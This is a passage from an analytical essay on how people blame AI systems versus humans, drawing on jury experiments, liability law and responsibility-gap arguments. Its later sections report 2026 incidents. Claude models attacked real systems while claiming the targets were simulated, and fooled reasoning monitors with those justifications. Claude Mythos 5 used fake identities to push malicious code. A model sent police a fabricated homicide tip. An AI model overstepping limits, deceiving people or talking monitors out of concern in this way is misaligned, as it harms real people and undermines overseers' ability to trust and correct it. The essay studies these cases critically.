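Of the 10 verdicts that crossed the fault cutoff for recovering damages, five came with no explanation and the other five had explanations that did not mention the rule. One person under the contributory negligence rule cut the novelist's fault from 20 percent to zero, explaining that he could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another, under a rule that bars victims with 50 percent of the fault from recovering damages, lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word.

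The contributory negligence result is weak evidence about real juries. Only 14 of the 58 verdicts in that group started with the victim's fault between 1 and 20 percent, the range the researchers chose for the test. In most of the others, jurors had no opportunity to make a small change.

### Blame that moves and blame that people share

When people blame a machine more, that doesn't prove they blame any human less. They may shift blame from one party to another, or share it among more parties by blaming a new one without blaming the others less.

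*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) found that people blamed both the machine and the humans responsible for it. Participants read about workplace and other accidents involving either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine", with all other details the same. They blamed the robot slightly more than the machine, but blamed the manager responsible for safety just as much in both versions. In another experiment, a military robot fired during a raid and a girl died. People blamed the robot more when it had better sensors and more independence, but their blame for the commanding officer and the operator did not change significantly.

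Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind. In one experiment, participants read about an AI that ranked hospital staff for vaccination or censored important news. It was described either as a program or as a character with an age, hobbies and a favourite film. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale. In a later experiment, an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. It was described either as an ordinary algorithm or as "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked to play guitar. This time, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the parties.

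| What changed in the story | How people rated blame | Change for the machine | Change for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine" became "autonomous robot" (Dawtry and Callan) | Separate scales, 1 to 7 | +0.29 | Manager +0.03 |
| The military robot became more sophisticated (Dawtry and Callan) | Separate scales, 1 to 7 | +0.58 | Officer −0.01, operator −0.17 |
| The AI gained a personality (Joo) | Separate scales, 1 to 7 | +0.67 | Company +0.41, programmers +0.35 |
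| The AI gained a personality (Joo) | Shares of 100% | +4.4 points | Company −6.3 points, programmer +2.8 points |

The company's blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100 percent. On separate scales, it rose slightly, though not significantly. With a fixed total, more blame for the AI means less for someone else, but it's still interesting that the company's share fell and the programmer's did not. The evidence is thin, because Joo reports p = .04 for the rise in the AI's share and .045 for the fall in the company's, both from one-sided tests. The usual two-sided test would roughly double these figures. Even as Tony, the AI received only 10 percent of the blame, less than half the company's share.

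How much fault the mock jurors assigned to the AI was barely related to how much they thought the AI systems they use every day can plan or feel (correlations of .12 and .11). This suggests that an AI's apparent mind has little effect on blame, but it is only indirect evidence against Joo's account because the jurors weren't rating the systems in the cases.

In the bank story, too, people seem mostly to have shared blame rather than shifted it. When Henry had asked only for money, adding the developer raised total blame from about 123 points to 187, so most of the developer's 82 points came on top of the blame for Henry and the AI. The best evidence that blame shifts is the large drop in Henry's blame when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two parts, because the rating scales did not force that drop.

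When a verdict form requires shares of blame to total 100 percent, blaming an additional party reduces the others' shares even if the juror blames them as much as before. If a juror felt exactly as the average participant did about the developer (82), the AI (68) and Henry (36), the form would show about 44, 37 and 19 percent. Without the developer, Henry's share would have been 40 percent. Including the developer therefore cuts Henry's share by about half, although the juror's blame for him falls by only about a quarter.

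### Punishing people who rely on machines

Blame ratings have no consequences for participants, so two experiments used real money. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports one of them, run in a German laboratory in 2019 with 149 people. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a bonus for someone else. The delegate was another participant in one group and an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

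People who failed after relying on the algorithm received an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who failed through their own work (p = .041). Delegating to a human made almost no difference (€0.83 against €0.73). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

The evidence for this is modest. The researchers tested the advantage of delegating separately in each group, but did not test whether the 44-cent advantage of delegating to the algorithm differed from the 10-cent advantage of delegating to a human. When the outcome was good, those who delegated to the algorithm also earned 32 cents more than those who relied on themselves. This difference was not significant, but people may have approved of using the algorithm. Nobody could punish the algorithm or rate how much it was to blame, so the experiment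 can't show that any blame moved to it. Participants also did not exploit the effect, since they delegated to the algorithm (56 percent) about as often as to a human (46 percent).

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found no such advantage for people who took advice from an AI. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person, urging them to be selfish or generous. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

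They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 if the advice had been selfish and 6.12 if it had been generous. Selfish advice therefore partly excused the choice, and ignoring generous advice made it look worse. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. After selfish advice, the averages were 4.33 with the AI adviser and 4.35 with the human one, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of one point fairly reliably.

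Participants held people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice more responsible than people who did so on a human's advice. However, they rated responsibility on a single slider running from the decision-maker to the adviser, so the result may mean only that they saw the AI as less responsible than a human adviser. They were not willing to pay more to punish people who had followed an AI's advice.

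The two experiments are compatible because they tested different situations. In the German laboratory, the algorithm did the task itself and made a mistake, whereas GPT-4 only gave advice and the human then knowingly chose the selfish option. Letting an AI do the work may shield a person from blame more than taking its advice does.

### Driverless cars

Studies of driverless cars seem to conflict on whether people blame the machine less than a human driver. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise, Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In 2021, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

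The studies made different comparisons. For the same crash, people might give a human driver 60 points of blame and an automated driver 70. If the two shared a car and both made mistakes, people might give the human 60 and the automation 40. Both findings could be true if people judge automation more leniently when a human has also made a mistake. But this explanation is incomplete, because blame for the AI that hacked the bank fell little, if at all, when a careless developer was also involved. Perhaps a person at the wheel is a more obvious alternative to blame than a distant company.

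The first pattern resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. In this pattern, however, the human driver had also made a mistake.

Dawtry and Callan review earlier studies that compared crashes at different levels of automation. With more automation, people generally blamed the person in the driver's seat less and the manufacturer more. Blame seems to move from one human party to another, which is reasonable if the manufacturer now controls the steering. In one of these studies, people blamed a driverless car more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver. Whether people seem harsh or lenient toward the driverless car therefore depends on which comparison the researcher makes.

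### What the law allows

American courts have ways to deal with a party who can't pay, and these match the two measures of leakage quite closely. Under vicarious liability, when an employee causes harm at work, the employer is liable for the employee's full share of the fault. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to the employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for paying the victim's entire compensation. If courts treated an AI like an employee, its share would go to the deployer in the same way, as the absolute measure assumes.

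When a defendant is insolvent or immune, courts and statutes more often rescale the remaining shares, as the proportional measure does. In 1983, a California court rescaled shares of 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent. Neither approach automatically covers AI. An AI system never appears on a real verdict form, so jurors who blame it have to assign that blame elsewhere without saying so.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products released from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so victims will not have to prove that the company was negligent. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be held liable for all of it. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

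Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability in the United States for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for hazardous substances. The change would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would not help them when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts on the absolute measure. It could also be expensive for small AI companies.

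Colorado passed a narrower rule in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, and it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. It would not cover the bank hacking or any of the four mock-jury cases, because none of them involves discrimination. If a company's software led an employer to reject an applicant unlawfully, jurors who blamed the software would have to divide that blame between the company that built it and the employer that relied on it.

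## Whether separate standards for machines weaken accountability and oversight

Courts can use rules to decide who pays for harm a machine causes. Outside court, users, journalists and engineers decide for themselves whom to criticise and what to demand, and the experiments suggest that they judge machines somewhat differently from people. They may think a machine should choose differently from a human in the same situation, or blame it differently for the same choice. Either separate standard could weaken accountability, which requires someone to answer for a harm and fix its cause, and oversight, which requires people to notice what a machine is doing and be able to stop it.

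### Harms that no one seems to answer for

The worry about accountability predates the experiments. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace it to the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control. A careful driver is not to blame for a crash if a wheel comes off a well-maintained car. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn. Such a machine's behaviour changes with use, so its designers, owners and users cannot fully control or predict it. If it also makes little sense to blame the machine, there is a responsibility gap.

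In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. In his view the aircraft can't be responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. He concludes that armies must not use such weapons, since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

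John Danaher added a claim about human psychology in 2016. The extended argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns and acts on its own can't be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some cases, no programmer, user or owner is justly to blame either.
3. Some harms therefore have no one who is justly to blame.
4. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold someone responsible and punish them.
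5. People will therefore sometimes look for a culprit where none exists.

Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and expects it to lead to misplaced blame. People may blame engineers who took every precaution, and companies may exploit "the quirks and biases of human blame-attribution" to steer blame toward their robots. If the desire to punish often goes unsatisfied, people may lose trust in the law.

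Philosophers who deny the gap usually dispute the second step. Sven Nyholm argues that supervisors can be responsible for harm done by those they supervise, and that this extends to people who supervise AI systems. A commander who can't predict what an aircraft will do can still decide not to send it. In the Path Model's terms, the commander had the capacity to prevent the harm, and arguably a duty to do so because he knew the aircraft was unpredictable. Simpson and Müller accept that gaps may arise but argue that in some domains the machines' benefits outweigh them.

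Nyholm's reply closes many gaps but probably not all. If the makers tested the aircraft thoroughly, the commander had good reason to trust it, and no one could have foreseen the bombing, then no one is to blame for it, just as no one is to blame for the wheel. The bombing is harder to accept than the crash because it looks like a crime rather than an accident, and the machine's apparent intent leads people to expect a culprit.

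Even in such a case, someone can owe an explanation. Kneer and Christen draw on a survey by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that distinguishes gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability. An accountability gap can arise, for example, when a public agency relies on software so opaque that the agency can't tell a citizen why it decided against them. A manufacturer might deserve no blame for a death and still have a duty to find out why it happened.

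### A war crime judged in three countries

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

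Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the general sent an AI or a human pilot. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average rating for the general and the pilot (human or AI) together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

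Most participants apparently saw no responsibility gap. They held the general responsible, and they also held the machine responsible, which Sparrow had expected people to find absurd. Kneer and Christen take this as evidence for Danaher's view that people want someone to blame. Their interpretation is only partly right, because they asked participants about responsibility but not about punishment. Someone can hold a general responsible without wanting him to suffer, and no participant read that the law had refused to punish anyone.

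Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse a commander who works with an AI system. But in their own data, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The total responsibility that people place on humans may still fall. Suppose, with invented numbers that fit the pattern, that participants gave the human pilot 6 points and his general 4, and gave the AI pilot and its general 5 each. The average is 5 in both versions, but in the second, half the responsibility rests on a machine that can't resign, pay compensation or stand trial.

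### Blame that stops at the machine

If people are satisfied once they have found something to blame, a machine that seems blameworthy protects the company that made it. Some results described earlier suggest this happens. When Joo's participants had to divide 100 percent of the fault, giving the AI a personality lowered the company's share. Blame leakage is a related problem, because blame that no longer falls on the machine does not always shift to the company.

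When participants could rate each party separately, they mostly blamed the machine and the humans together, and Kneer and Christen's participants blamed the general more. Makers seem most likely to escape blame when people must divide a fixed total of it, or when no one mentions the makers. Chen and Xie's participants judged the mine robot more strictly once they read that engineers had programmed it. Naming the people behind a machine may therefore improve accountability more than persuading the public that machines can't be blamed.

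In a recent case in Philadelphia, critics directed their criticism at the developer. During a test, a model made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials then met the company's representatives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

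Blaming the model could not have addressed that complaint, since detecting and reporting the tip was Anthropic's job. But Anthropic is well known and had reported the incident itself. The police might have had more trouble finding someone to hold responsible for an agent that a small firm had assembled from several other companies' products.

### The person nearest the machine

People can also blame a human operator who had little control over the machine. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

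Suppose the mining company has a foreman watch 40 repair robots on a screen and gives him a button that stops any of them. One robot throws a switch, which leads to a death, and the foreman has three seconds to notice and react. Afterwards, people see that he had a button and conclude that he could have prevented the death. In the Path Model's terms, they have overestimated his capacity.

The experimental evidence for crumple zones is thin, because the human driver in the shared-driving study had also made a mistake. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a milder version of the problem. Delivery robots in public often depend on construction workers, service workers and passers-by to accommodate them when something goes wrong. Stedtler and Leventi argue that people may come to expect this help from groups that already do much of this work, and blame those groups disproportionately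 if they don't give it. This is a prediction, and the paper does not measure blame.

People's preferences may help create crumple zones. When Bigman and Gray's participants could choose who should decide about a risky operation, most wanted a doctor advised by a computer. This keeps a human in charge, but the doctor will also have to answer to the patient's family if the computer's advice was bad.

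However, Monroe and Malle found that people readily lower their blame when they learn of mitigating facts. If the mine's investigators publish how much warning the foreman had and how many robots he was watching, the public should blame him less. The company will usually hold those records, so this remedy depends on a rule that makes it disclose them. Some supervisors will still deserve blame. Nyholm's argument applies much better to a general who could have kept the aircraft on the ground than to a foreman who had three seconds to act.

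Persuading people not to blame machines could lead them to blame the foreman more, because he is the only one left to blame if they still want a culprit and know nothing about the engineers.

### Reasons that satisfy the listener

A justification can reduce criticism even when it has little to do with what caused the act, and overseers then stop asking questions too early. Anthropic's investigations provide an example.

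In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. If they had been in one, attacking the target would have been permissible, since it would have harmed no one and the exercise required it.

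Anthropic withdrew this account in a later assessment, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that no one was being harmed, as hurried human investigators had.

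Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar pattern in an incident of their own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

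According to Bot Mutiny, AISI found that the model often gave incorrect reasons for thinking its target was simulated, but never for thinking it was real. Random mistakes would sometimes have gone the other way. AISI said the pattern could indicate motivated reasoning, but that it could not confirm this without further experiments and information it lacks about the model's training.

Machines' stated reasons can still be useful for oversight. The models' claims about a simulation gave investigators something specific to check, and the claims did not hold up. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. A separate standard could therefore strengthen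 oversight. People ordinarily give some weight to a colleague's account of their own motives, but they should probably give less to a model's account until someone has tested whether its stated reasons predict what it does.

### Machines that intervene and machines that defer

The remaining argument, about design, is an inference from the dilemma studies. People tend to blame robots more than humans for failing to intervene, so a company that wants to avoid blame might build robots that intervene on their own instead of waiting for a person. If many companies did this, people would have fewer chances to stop a machine before it acted.

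The published averages support only a weak version of this claim. In the mine experiments, holding back usually reduced blame less for the robot than for a human, but in most of them people blamed the robot no more for holding back than for acting.

The robot in the mine stories also never defers to a person. It decides alone whether to act or do nothing, whereas a deferring robot would radio the foreman and follow his answer. People might see deferring as the robot doing its job. If the foreman answered too late and four miners died, they might blame the robot for waiting, the foreman for being slow or the company for requiring the call. An experimenter could test this by adding the radio call as a third option.

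It is also unclear how much designers care about this kind of blame. Customers who pay for an AI agent want it to finish its work, and that pressure to act may be much stronger than any in the mine experiments.

### Why machines might need norms of their own

The arguments so far treat a separate standard mainly as a risk, but people already hold one another to different norms according to role. A surgeon may cut a patient open, a lifeguard must attempt a rescue that a passer-by may leave to others, and a judge must not hear a friend's case. These differences don't weaken accountability, because everyone knows who holds which role and what it requires. A robot or AI agent might occupy another such role.

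It is also reasonable to demand different things of machines than of people. Robots can be required to let people switch them off, which no employer can require of a worker, and tiredness or a horror of killing can't excuse what a robot does.

Scale is perhaps the best reason for a separate norm. A repairman who trusts his judgment over the rules, and would be wrong in one case out of a hundred, may face only one such case in his life. If a company installs the same judgment in a million agents that each face one such case, they will make about 10,000 errors. The agents may also make the same kind of error, so that every copy fails in the same unusual situation. Chen and Xie add that programmers, unlike a repairman at the switch, have time and foresight, which may lead people to expect more of them.

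Microsoft released draft norms of this kind on 14 September 2026, in a 37-page code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as a guide for development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

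Few people would accept that last norm for humans without exceptions. They may admire a nurse who breaks a hospital rule to get a dying patient a drug in time. The nurse can be wrong, but colleagues can question her the same day, and her decision affects one ward. If a model learns that rules give way to good enough reasons, its developer can't easily predict which reasons will qualify. In the cybersecurity tests, the models repeatedly produced reasons to continue.

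Suppose the company in the mine scenario forbids its robots to touch the switch without permission, and no one answers the radio. A robot that follows the rule lets four miners die, and people may blame it more than they would blame a repairman who did the same. The public would then be blaming the robot for doing what the developer's norm requires. But because the company chose the rule, people can ask the company to defend it. That is harder to demand when a robot's restraint comes from training that no one can explain.

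Anthropic has also published norms for its models, in a document it calls a constitution. In a passage quoted by Semafor, Anthropic tells Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". That looks stricter than the norm most people apply to each other, since many think a white lie about a birthday present is harmless. The difference in scale may again justify the stricter norm, because a model's white lies would reach a great many people.

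A common standard also has advantages, since people can apply it without reading a company's constitution and it prevents a developer from setting itself an easy test. A separate norm could also become a lower one if a company dismissed its model's deception as a known software limitation when an employee would be fired for the same act. The objection to separate norms is strongest when the developer alone writes the norm and judges whether its model has met it. Microsoft opened its draft to public consultation, according to Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page, which partly addresses the concern about who writes the norm but not the concern about who judges compliance.

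A workable compromise would be to give machines different, possibly stricter, rules of conduct, while keeping a victim's claim to an explanation and compensation the same whether a person or a machine caused the harm. This would allow value forks between people and machines without treating a harm as less important because no human intended it.

### "A severe form of dishonesty"

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainers to accept it. They did not, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world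 harm resulted. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

"Dishonesty" normally implies an agent that knows the truth and means to hide it. According to the Path Model, the word leads people to treat the act as intentional and ask what reasons the AI had. It is just as accurate to say that a company's product sent fraudulent messages to strangers during a government test. That description directs attention to the people who could have prevented the messages, and to whether they should have.

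People at both AISI and Anthropic could have acted differently. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it with some safety filters disabled. The task's instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had, to some degree, enabled the behaviour, and it now states that test environments must prevent harm however models behave. Anthropic had trained the model. It admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that seen in the earlier incidents, and that it could find no single root cause for those incidents in the training.

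Moral language may deflect blame from a company, because a model described as a liar sounds like a rogue employee, and the public tends to treat an employer as less guilty than the employee who lied. But the history of Anthropic's statements suggests that this language can also draw blame toward the company. Anthropic first described the earlier incidents as closer to operational failures and pointed to misconfigured tests that an outside partner had built. When it later wrote of recklessness and biased reasoning, it pointed to a model it had trained itself and said that Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail.

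The published constitution strengthens this effect. Without it, Anthropic could have described the fake identities as an unexpected output. Because the company had told the public that Claude would almost never deceive anyone, the word "dishonesty" amounts to an admission that Claude fell short of Anthropic's own standard. Semafor made that comparison in its report on the incident. The word therefore leads readers to hold Anthropic more accountable if they remember that it trained the model, though it may have the opposite effect on other readers.

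Anthropic judged that the model had overstepped its limits somewhat less severely than in the worst of the earlier incidents, because it had first tried permitted approaches and the faulty instructions had made success that way "very difficult, if not impossible". People make the same kind of allowance for a human who breaks a rule after honest attempts to follow it. But excusing the model here also partly excuses Anthropic, which trained it, and shifts some of the responsibility to AISI, which ran the test. The judgment may well be fair, but Anthropic had an interest in reaching it.

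For that reason, outside scrutiny probably matters more than vocabulary. Anthropic found that its newer models misbehaved less often. AISI's own analysis, published the same day, cautioned that these models also stated more often that they were being evaluated, so the improvement might not reflect better alignment. Anthropic is also giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access for an independent review.

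An experiment could measure how moral language about a model affects whom readers blame and what changes they want. Some readers would read that the model had been severely dishonest, and others that Anthropic's product had sent fraudulent messages during a test. Both groups would then rate the model, Anthropic and AISI on separate blame scales and write down what each of the three should do differently. The written answers might be more revealing than the ratings, because a reader who blames only the model has not identified anyone who can retrain it or disconnect the next test from the internet.
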